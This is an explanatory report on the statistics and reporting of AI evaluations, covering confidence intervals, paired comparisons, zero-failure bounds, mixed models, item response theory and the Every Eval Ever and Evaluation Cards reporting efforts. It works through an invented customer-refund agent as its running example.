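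Pre-training was the main exception. Models that had first learned from a large, loosely related collection of data improved by more than 10 per cent on the team's combined score, but lost a little accuracy on familiar data. Training on images paired with text gave the best results. Language models also start with broad pre-training, so their gains may be more general, but the study tested only image tasks.

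CSET infers that regulators shouldn't try to write a single technical test for reliability or robustness. The evidence supports this for image classifiers, including Croce and colleagues' finding in RobustBench that attack-resistant models were markedly underconfident, which worsened their calibration. So even if the refund agent handled typos well, it would still need to be tested in Portuguese and against attempts at fraud.

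## Calculating uncertainty and comparing systems

A retailer tests its refund agent on 200 conversations, and the agent handles 160, or 80 per cent, correctly. The figure would probably have differed a little if the retailer had written 200 other conversations or run the same ones a day later. A confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be, but the usual calculation accounts for only some of their causes.

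| Source of variation | Example | Does an ordinary interval include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Items drawn | Another 200 customers would have had easier or harder requests | Yes |
| Repeated runs | The agent answers the same customer differently the next day | Yes, if the agent attempts each item once |
| Related items | Ten of the conversations concern the same broken kettle | No |
| Judge error | The judge overlooks some invented refund policies | No |
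| Laboratory choices | Another laboratory would use a different scaffold | No |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a reported margin of error of 5 points should be 10. The Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference account for judge error, but only tests in several laboratories can show how much a laboratory's own choices affect the results.

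### The interval for one score

If the items are independent and the agent attempts each one once, the standard error of a success rate p on n items is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the refund agent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 5.5 points, from 74.5 to 85.5 per cent. If the retailer repeated the test many times with new conversations, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of items next to every score.

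The calculation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor when a test has few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of systems whose true success rates they knew. With 100 items, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When a system gets all 20 items right on a 20-item test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the system never fails.

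Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 successes in 20 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent. For the refund agent, it runs from 73.9 to 85.0 per cent, hardly different from the ordinary interval. Since it takes no extra work, laboratories may as well use it for every simple success rate. Bowyer and colleagues also suggest a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a stated starting assumption, called a prior. If the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, the lower limit for 20 out of 20 is again 84 per cent.

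### Comparing two systems

Two versions of the agent now take the same 200 conversations. Version A handles 164 correctly (82 per cent) and version B 156 (78 per cent). With only these totals, a reader can calculate the standard error of the difference by squaring the two standard errors, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is 4.0 points, so the interval for A's 4-point lead runs from −3.8 to 11.8 points.

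That calculation ignores the fact that both versions faced the same customers. If both find the same conversations hard, an unlucky choice of conversations lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap. With a correlation r between their results, the standard error of the paired difference is:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

A correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results reduces the standard error of A's lead to 2.8 points. Both versions then succeed in about 144 conversations and both fail in 24, while A alone succeeds in 20 and B alone in 12. Only the 32 conversations on which they disagree help decide between them. The interval for A's lead narrows to −1.5 to 9.5 points. The retailer still can't tell which version is better, but it has ruled out a large advantage for B.

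Checking whether two systems' intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test of whether their scores differ. For scores near 80 per cent on 200 items, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 11 points, but a gap of 7.8 points is significant in an unpaired comparison and 5.5 points is enough in a paired one.

A correlation of about 0.5 between two models' results on the same items seems typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error was usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score, as it would be with a correlation of 0.5. Readers who lack the item results can therefore use one model's standard error as a rough estimate of the paired standard error. All of Wang's data came from tests of correct answers, so this rule may not hold for refusals or unsafe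 behaviour.

Comparing many systems also makes false positives more likely. If a laboratory makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems, the chance that at least one difference looks significant at the 5 per cent level is 64 per cent. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public ranking and corrected for the number of comparisons. After this correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. The data can't establish the order of those neighbours, though they may still differ in quality.

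### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

Running each conversation several times reduces one part of the uncertainty. Let V_items be the variance between items in the agent's chance of success, and V_runs the average variance between runs of the same item. With K runs of each item:

standard error = √((V_items + V_runs/K)/n)

If an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, V_items and V_runs add up to 0.16. If V_items is 0.06 and V_runs is 0.10, running each conversation five times lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.0 points. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 1.7, because the retailer would still have just 200 conversations. A laboratory that treated the five runs as 1,000 independent conversations would understate the standard error at 1.3 points. It should average the runs of each conversation first and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

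A different mistake is to run the whole benchmark several times and report only how much the total scores vary. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on this spread, which ignores the uncertainty from the choice of items. Total scores also give a less precise estimate of run-to-run variation than the results for each item. In Wang's simulation of 100 items and five runs, estimates from the totals had about 500 times the variance.

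Repeated runs are most useful in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the variation between items. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve half of them, Wang finds that a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant when testers run each problem once and ignore the pairing. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

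Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variation. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, V_items is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right on every run. V_runs falls to zero, but V_items triples to 1/4, so the total stays the same and more runs can no longer reduce it. Wang saw a similar effect on CRUXEval, a programming benchmark, where lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 moved variation from runs to items and left the total almost unchanged.

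### Related items

Test writers often produce several items from one idea, such as five wordings of a complaint or one question in ten languages. If the agent misunderstands the complaint, it will probably fail all five, so the five results contain less information than five separate complaints would. Miller adds a term for this:

clustered standard error² = ordinary standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

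Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair of different items in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If the 200 conversations are 40 complaints with five wordings each, and results for two wordings of the same complaint have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.9 points. The 200 conversations then give about as precise an estimate as 67 independent ones would.

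The effect of clustering on the standard error varies widely across real benchmarks. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which repeats school mathematics problems in several languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, with about three questions per passage, they were 0.51 and 0.46.

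This correction also needs plenty of data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, intervals from clustered standard errors were still too narrow on small tests, so a test with twenty wordings of each of ten complaints would still be weak after the correction.

### How many items a comparison needs

Before testing, a laboratory can calculate how many items it needs to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5 per cent significance level:

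n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the two systems' results on one item. For two systems that each score about 80 per cent, with one run per item, V is 0.16 if they are tested on the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.32 if each is tested on a separate set of items.

| True difference | Items needed if both take the same ones | Items needed for each system if they take different ones |
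|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 126 | 252 |
| 5 points | 503 | 1,005 |
| 3 points | 1,396 | 2,791 |

Even with pairing, the retailer's test of 200 conversations would detect a 4-point difference only 29 per cent of the time. The number of items needed rises with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

In a similar example with no run-to-run variation, Miller calculates that 969 items are enough to detect a 3-point difference, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Under the assumptions of his next example, where answers vary between runs, detecting the same difference with one run per item would require about 3,900 items. More runs per item can partly offset this increase. With 198 items, he calculates that going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

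### When no failure occurs

Ordinary intervals are least useful for the result that safety testers most hope to see, which is no failures at all. If failures have a true rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. After 200 conversations without a wrong refund, the limit is 1.5 per cent, so an agent that serves a million customers could still make 15,000 wrong refunds. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of failure-free trials needed to bring the limit below 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent. A single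 failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If a judge catches only 90 per cent of failures, a result with no detected failures gives a limit of about 3.3/n.

Different confidence levels give different limits. *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many records in a collection meet a condition, uses 90 per cent confidence and so gets 2.3/n. A laboratory should therefore state its confidence level and decide before the test what limit it would accept. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) set a maximum of 20 per cent before testing an automated evaluator. It found no false alarms among 20 components, which gave an upper limit of 13.9 per cent, so it called the result safe. A reader who required a limit below 10 per cent would not call the same result safe.

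Finding zero failures is less informative the rarer the failure is. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models respond when tools occasionally fail. Its first analysis found no tool failures in the 90 groups of trials with the lowest intended failure rates. The software was supposed to cause failures at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 trials, but each group had only 50 trials. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 50 has a 95 per cent chance of containing no failures.

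*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a test that finds no harm can't be informative evidence of safety. For example, if an agent causes harm in 1 conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will find nothing about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for a perfectly safe agent. The theorem applies to one scoring rule at a time, so testers can sometimes get round it by counting a more common event that comes before the harm, such as opening the wrong customer's account. They then have to show how often that event leads to harm.

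The result of the 3/n rule also depends on what counts as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report zero or near-zero results. One developer had run a single task repeatedly, and another had counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. If a model fails at 20 hacking challenges with 30 attempts at each, treating these as 600 independent trials gives an upper limit of 0.5 per cent. Treating the 20 challenges as the trials gives a more useful figure, an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the share of similar challenges that the model could solve within 30 attempts. Readers can't calculate either limit if a report gives "0 per cent" without the number of trials.

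### Accuracy on these items and on similar items

Whether a score's uncertainty should account for the choice of items depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected success rate on the benchmark's fixed set of items, while generalised accuracy is its expected success rate on the wider class of items from which those could have come.

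Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy may have the same estimate but different uncertainty. With five runs of each of the 200 conversations, and the variances used above, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is √(0.10/(5 × 200)), or 1.0 point, because only the runs vary. For generalised accuracy it is 2.0 points, because the conversations vary too. The retailer could report 80 per cent with a margin of 2.0 points for these conversations and 3.9 points for similar ones.

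Using the ordinary formula for both benchmark and generalised accuracy makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. Using the narrower benchmark interval for a claim about similar items makes that interval too narrow, which is more dangerous. According to NIST's web summary of the report, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Two laboratories could therefore analyse the same results and disagree about whether one model was better, because one estimated benchmark accuracy and the other generalised accuracy.

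Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity if the test items are all that matters, as with a legal checklist of 50 disclosures that the agent must make. For most tests, generalised accuracy is closer to what the reader wants. But estimating it assumes that the items were drawn at random from a defined class, which test writers hardly ever do. Its wider interval therefore covers only other conversations that the same writers might have produced.

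### A simple mixed model

AI 800-3 also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which biologists and social scientists have long used to separate several sources of variation at once. A simple version for test results is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a_s − d_i, where d_i follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here p is the chance that system s succeeds on item i. The left side is the log-odds, which converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, positive or negative. The system's ability, a_s, is a fixed effect, meaning that the model estimates it separately for each system. The item's difficulty, d_i, is a random effect, meaning that the model treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population and estimates their spread, σ. The model is called "mixed" because it has both kinds of effect, and "generalised" because it works with the log-odds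 of success instead of the score itself.

A system with an ability of 1.39 has an 80 per cent chance of success on an item of average difficulty, 60 per cent on an item with difficulty 1, and 92 per cent on an item with difficulty −1. The harder item lowers the chance by 20 percentage points, while the easier one raises it by only 12. As a result, when the standard deviation of difficulty (σ) is 1, the system's generalised accuracy is about 76 per cent rather than 80. Evaluators therefore have to average over the whole distribution of difficulties before they report a success rate.

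Specialists can add terms to a statistical model to account for other sources of variation. For example, all wordings of the same complaint can share a term. Encarnación and colleagues gave each prompt its own random effect when they compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's programming interface, because every prompt appeared several times in their data.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). The mixed models gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simple averages. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave the narrowest intervals, followed by averaging repeated runs and then the ordinary formula.

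The difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged about 83 per cent on both a task with simple tables and a task on logical fallacies. Results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than results on the fallacy task. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore write more table questions but run the fallacy questions more often.

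The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple model above assumes, for example, that an item hard for one system is equally hard for all the others, which is false if one developer trained its system on some of the items. NIST says that the models allow some checks of such assumptions, and claims greater precision only for models that fit the data well.

### Sparse data and several levels

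The UK AI Security Institute recommends Bayesian mixed models, mainly because agent tests are expensive and may have fewer than 20 results per task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the Institute's method and software. The models have several levels, such as items within benchmarks and benchmarks within fields. An estimate based on little data moves towards the average of its group, which makes extreme results from small samples less likely to mislead.

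In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47 per cent of 1,257 coding items and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items gives 78 per cent, because most of them are reasoning items. The multilevel model puts overall performance midway between the two fields, which is more sensible if coding and reasoning matter equally, though a plain average of the two percentages would do the same. With only two fields, the data contain very little information about how performance varies between fields, so the width of the interval for overall performance depends heavily on the prior.

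Agent results don't always fit the simplest statistical models. In an analysis of GAIA, a general-assistance benchmark, UK AISI found that AI models solved many tasks either every time or never. A statistical model that allowed for this extra spread in success rates fitted the data better than one that did not.

A good test of whether two systems are equivalent sets a margin beforehand, such as 3 points, and requires the whole interval for the difference between them to lie within it. Luettgau and colleagues instead treat two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This advice is unsafe because two agents with five results each could easily meet that condition just by having very wide intervals.

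### Why more items do not settle a ranking of models

Mixed models can also show how much a ranking depends on the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. They calculated a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with n_i items and n_s scaffolds, it is:

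stability of the ranking = V_M / (V_M + V_MI/n_i + V_MS/n_s + V_E/(n_i × n_s))

V_M is the variance between models that persists across items and scaffolds. V_MI is the variance that arises because different models do well on different items, V_MS is the variance that arises because different models do well with different scaffolds, and V_E is the remaining variance. Adding items shrinks every term in the denominator that contains n_i, but not V_MS/n_s. If V_M and V_MS are equal and the laboratory uses two scaffolds, the coefficient can't exceed 0.67, however many items it uses.

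Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were very stable, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models were less stable, with coefficients from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited items of the same kind would have raised these by at most 0.097. A retailer choosing between two finished agents can therefore trust a leaderboard more than a government can when it wants to know which model is more capable. For rankings across different kinds of task, spreading the same number of items over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75.

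The exact values are uncertain because nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. But extra items can't replace extra scaffolds whatever the values are, since this follows from the formula.

### Systems that took different items

All the comparisons so far are easiest when the systems take the same items. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, can compare systems that took different ones. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses to compare language models as graders:

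chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

This is the mixed model above in different notation, where θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If one agent gets 70 per cent on items of difficulty −1 and another gets 70 per cent on items of difficulty 1, their abilities are −0.15 and 1.85. On an item of difficulty 0, the first has an expected success rate of 46 per cent and the second 86 per cent.

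A common extension multiplies θ − b by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger systems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an item with a discrimination of about 2.45. As ability rises from half a unit below the item's difficulty to half a unit above, the chance of success on such an item rises from 23 to 77 per cent, compared with 38 to 62 per cent for an item with a discrimination of 1.

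Ability has no natural zero or unit, so two laboratories that fit the statistical model separately get two unrelated scales. To link the scales, the laboratories need anchors, which are items that both used or systems that both tested. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses systems as the anchors. This is much easier than using people as anchors, because a system can take every part of a very long test.

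*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the conditions for a meaningful common scale. The items must measure the number of abilities the statistical model assumes, usually one. Among systems of equal ability, success on one item must not help predict success on another. The model's curve must fit each item, and each item must work the same way for every group of systems.

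Language models can break each of these conditions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* points out that two items may depend on another shared factor even though the model doesn't remember one when it answers the other. For instance, an agent that can't operate the payment tool will fail every item that needs it, even if it understands the refund policy well. Contamination makes an item easy for only some systems, which is especially harmful if that item is an anchor. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that a badly chosen anchor can hide real differences between groups in some items and create false ones in others. Adding anchors makes the link more precise only if the new ones are sound.

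METR's change of task suite shows how weak the link between two versions of a test can be. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared the time horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old suite, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one, so multiplying all the old results by a single factor would not convert them properly. With only seven systems, the 95 per cent interval for the 2.3 figure runs from about 2.0 to 2.6. Detecting a 10 per cent departure from a single-factor conversion would take roughly 23 to 31 systems measured on both suites.

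The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places the capability of models and the difficulty of whole benchmarks on one scale. An S-shaped curve and a straight line with cut-offs at 0 and 100 per cent predicted held-back results about equally well, yet the two can imply different distances between systems near the top or bottom of a benchmark. Wang also cites earlier work in which item response theory fitted language models poorly, and argues that large run-to-run variation makes the difficulty of single items hard to estimate. A common scale is therefore better for tracking broad trends than for separating two systems of similar capability.

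### When simpler methods suffice

For one system tested on several hundred unrelated items, the ordinary standard error or the Wilson interval is enough. For two systems tested on the same items, a paired difference is enough, after averaging any repeated runs. If the items fall into many groups, clustered standard errors are easier to calculate and explain than a mixed model and require fewer assumptions.

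A mixed model is worth using when several sources of variation matter at once, when some systems have missing results, or when each task has only a few runs. Item response theory is a last resort for comparing systems that were tested on different items. If a laboratory can still run both systems on the same 500 items, the comparison will nearly always be more trustworthy than one based on a statistical link between two old tests.

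Luettgau and colleagues' flowchart for choosing a method starts with the rule that a system with deterministic output needs no statistics. That is right for benchmark accuracy, where a second run would give the same score, but wrong for generalised accuracy. A refund agent that always gives the same answer to the same customer would still get a different score on another 200 customers. If it scored 80 per cent on the first 200, its margin of error would still be 5.5 points.

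## Recording and publishing results

A reader who has only a pass rate can't do most of the calculations needed for a fair comparison. A paired comparison requires the result for each item, an upper limit on the failure rate after zero failures requires the number of trials, and correcting for a judge's mistakes requires its sensitivity and specificity. Laboratories usually have this information when they finish a test, but they don't publish much of it.

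### A minimum record

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI Safety Institute (part of the government department ISED), proposes that evaluators report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. This covers most of what a reader needs to interpret a score. To repeat the test, another laboratory also needs the test items, the exact prompts, the software versions and the rule for invalid runs.

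The sample record below describes an invented test of how easily fraudsters can get money out of the refund agent. For each entry, the last column shows which comparison readers couldn't make if the entry were missing.

| Field | Sample entry | Comparison blocked if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and construct | Resistance to fraudulent refund requests, to help a retailer decide whether to launch | With any other "refund safety" score, which may measure something else |
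| Tester and date | Independent laboratory, paid by the retailer; 3 to 7 August 2026 | Between developers' own results and outside ones, or between results before and after an update |
| System | Exact model version, on the developer's own service, with the fraud filter on | Between models, because the host or the filter could explain a difference |
| Items | 200 requests in English, version 1.2, with a digital fingerprint of each | With any system that may have taken different items |
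| Prompts and settings | Full instructions; temperature 1; medium reasoning effort; 4,000 tokens per reply | Between models that may have had unequal room to reason |
| Harness and scaffold | Inspect, with its version number; order and payment tools; 30 messages; no internet | Between models, because the scaffold could explain a difference |
| Elicitation | None; the retailer's own instructions | With a system that somebody tuned for weeks |
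| Attempts | Ten per request; the attacker rewords after each refusal | Between attack success rates |
| Scoring | A program checks the payment database; code attached; no judge | With results from another scorer, whose errors may differ |
| Invalid runs | 14 time-outs, each rerun once; no run excluded | With a laboratory that discards such runs or counts them as failures |
| Result | Fraud succeeded on 24 of 200 requests: 12 per cent, 95 per cent interval 8.2 to 17.2; lower is better | Any test of whether a difference exceeds chance |
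| Item results | Outcome and transcript of every attempt | Paired comparisons, and comparisons at fewer attempts |
| Limits and withheld material | English only; attack wording available to the developer and government institutes | With tests in other languages, or by laboratories without access to the attacks |

Omitting a single entry, such as the number of attempts, can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the fraudsters in this test succeeded on 5 of the 200 requests (2.5 per cent) at the first attempt, and another laboratory reports a 5 per cent attack success rate for a rival agent on the same requests without giving the number of attempts. The rival looks much safer if the laboratory made ten attempts at each request, because the comparable rate in this test was 12 per cent, but less safe if it made only one.

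Test items need dates, just as models do. ISED gives the example of a question about who is currently Prime Minister of Canada, since the correct answer can change after an election. The test's purpose needs a date too, because a laboratory that writes it down after the test can choose a purpose that suits the score.

An outside tester often can't complete every field, because a commercial service may not disclose details such as the model's numerical precision. The tester should then write "unknown", because a blank could also mean that nobody checked or that the default applied.

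### The Every Eval Ever schema

If every laboratory kept such a record in its own layout, comparing a thousand results would still take weeks of copying. Every Eval Ever, the common format that Batzner and colleagues propose, lets software read them all. It has five blocks:

- *Source:* who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, and whether the result comes from a run or from a paper or leaderboard.
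- *Model:* its name and developer, and the hosting company or local software that ran it.
- *Settings:* temperature, token limit and similar choices, plus the tools and sandbox for agents.
- *Results:* each score with its metric, range, uncertainty and direction. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor as a share of programming problems solved.
- *Item-level data:* an optional second file with the prompts, outputs and scores, and an agent's tool calls.

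Contributors have to supply little more than the source, harness, model, metric and score. The settings, the date of the test and the item-level file are all optional. Batzner and colleagues made them optional because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. That is sensible for a historical collection, but it means the fraud test's record would still be valid without its temperature, attempt budget or confidence interval. Laboratories that publish new tests should treat the optional fields as compulsory.

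Converters fill in the format from Inspect, HELM and LM Evaluation Harness logs, so evaluators don't have to retype anything. The Inspect converter keeps details that published reports often omit, such as the judge's instructions, the sandbox configuration and the limits on the agent. Volunteers have written other converters for public leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

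Conversion can introduce errors. If an item in a log from LM Evaluation Harness has no numerical score, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer as wrong. Anyone who recalculates the average from the item file will count the missing score as a failure by the model. Leaving the score blank would be safer and would fit the project's rule that contributors record missing settings as missing.

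A validation program checks each submission for required fields, correct data types and permitted values, and warns about likely duplicates. It does not check whether the values are accurate, so if a contributor enters a temperature of 0 for a run that used 1, the record will pass.

The project keeps conflicting results side by side, and its maintainers don't decide which of two valid runs is right. Each run gets its own identifier, so the collection can hold both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, each labelled with its harness. If somebody submitted a third score without naming the harness, the validator would accept it with a warning.

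Accepted records also stay in place. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record and links the two. A retracted record remains visible, with a flag and a reason, so that earlier analyses can still be repeated. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had used an outdated harness, the maintainers would mark the record as disputed and invite a new one. No dispute had arisen when Batzner and colleagues described this procedure, so it was untested. The policy suits researchers, who want to study disagreements, but is less convenient for a retailer that needs one number and has to work out which record applies to its own set-up.

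### How often the fields are filled

By May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, in 31 source formats. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each format supplied certain fields, then averaged across the formats.

| Field | Average share filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100 per cent |
| Source of the benchmark | 96 per cent |
| Metric | 77 per cent |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30 per cent |
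| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27 per cent |
| Temperature | 23 per cent |
| Maximum tokens | 23 per cent |

These averages give a small leaderboard the same weight as a source with 100,000 results. The inference platform is missing or unknown for 98 per cent of individual results. That figure mostly reflects gaps in the data from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, which supplies about 71 per cent of the results.

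Neither percentage shows how many testers failed to report their settings. A tester who runs a model locally should leave the platform blank and name the local software in another field. A temperature given in a paper's appendix may also be missing from the collection. Readers of the collection lack the information either way. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests to recover it would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one, not counting agent tests or repeated runs.

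They acknowledge other limits. The format works best for text-based tests of single models and only partly covers images, human preference ratings and groups of agents. Analysts have to remove duplicates themselves. The format can show that two runs gave different results, as it did in the HELM reruns, but can't always explain why. Its usefulness also depends on laboratories choosing to contribute, and developers may continue to leave out the settings of their commercial systems.

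### Evaluation Cards

A complete record can still be hard to read. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that combines Every Eval Ever's results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The website shows four signals beside the scores.

| Signal | How the website calculates it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result without a temperature or token limit; agent results also need the harness, the plan and the limits on the run | A result can pass without its prompt, host or hardware |
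| Completeness | Share of 28 documentation fields filled for the benchmark | Measures paperwork, not the quality of the test |
| Provenance | Shows whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and lists known risks of the benchmark | Relies on what testers declare about themselves |
| Comparability | Flags scores for the same model and metric that differ by more than 5 per cent, and lists differences in settings | Ignores chance variation |

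Few results pass even the short reproducibility check. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric were missing at least one field. All the results for agents lacked both the plan and the limits.

Both developers and third parties documented their results poorly, but developers did worse. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection had results from both the developer and a third party. The developers' entries contained none of the basic reproducibility fields, and the third parties' entries contained only 16.6 per cent of them on average. Developers know what settings they used, so ignorance can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from the collection process, since a setting in a footnote of a developer's announcement counts as missing if no converter picked it up.

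Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Developers were the only source for 15.1 per cent of results on agent benchmarks but 0.8 per cent of those on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure is mildly reassuring about public benchmarks, but it doesn't cover the unpublished tests that developers rely on when they release a model.

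When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 cases, or 51.9 per cent. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, for example, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. Chance explains some of these differences. If two laboratories each run the same 200 items once, with a run-to-run variance of 0.10, their scores will differ by more than 5 percentage points about 11 per cent of the time. That is far below 51.9 per cent, so differences in method probably explain many of the rest.

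Some of the disagreements may be false, however, because the website can mistake different models or benchmarks for the same one. It has to match names that are written differently, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, it matched 98.3 per cent of the models correctly but only 77.4 per cent of the benchmarks. One flagged case is Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 20.9 and 61.8 per cent from two organisations. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models. Recording the exact version would show whether they do.

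The median completeness score of 10.7 per cent needs similar caution, because it mainly reflects how many benchmarks have yet to be covered by the tool that supplies most of the documentation fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from that tool. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93 per cent for completeness and the others 11 per cent.

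Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, so they give no grades and set no pass mark. A bad test can still be well documented, but the documentation makes its faults easier to find.

### The case for selective disclosure

Publishing everything would damage some tests and make others dangerous. Public test items are prone to contamination because models may be trained on them. A published set of questions about making biological weapons could help somebody make one, and a full transcript of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it.

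ISED argues for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for hazardous datasets, attack methods that would help criminals, and items at risk of contamination. An evaluator who withholds a dataset should still explain how its writers built and validated it, and provide harmless invented examples where possible. In the fraud test, the laboratory could publish everything except the wording of the attacks and the transcripts that contain it. Readers could then interpret the 12 per cent figure, but only laboratories with access to the attacks could repeat the test.

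ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developers who have to fix the problems. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sets out a more detailed scheme for biology tests. The public would generally learn the research question, the type of test, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted networks would also receive the detailed methods and a full description of the threat. Only those responsible for fixing a specific vulnerability would learn about it, at least until a fix is ready or a set time has passed, such as 12 months.

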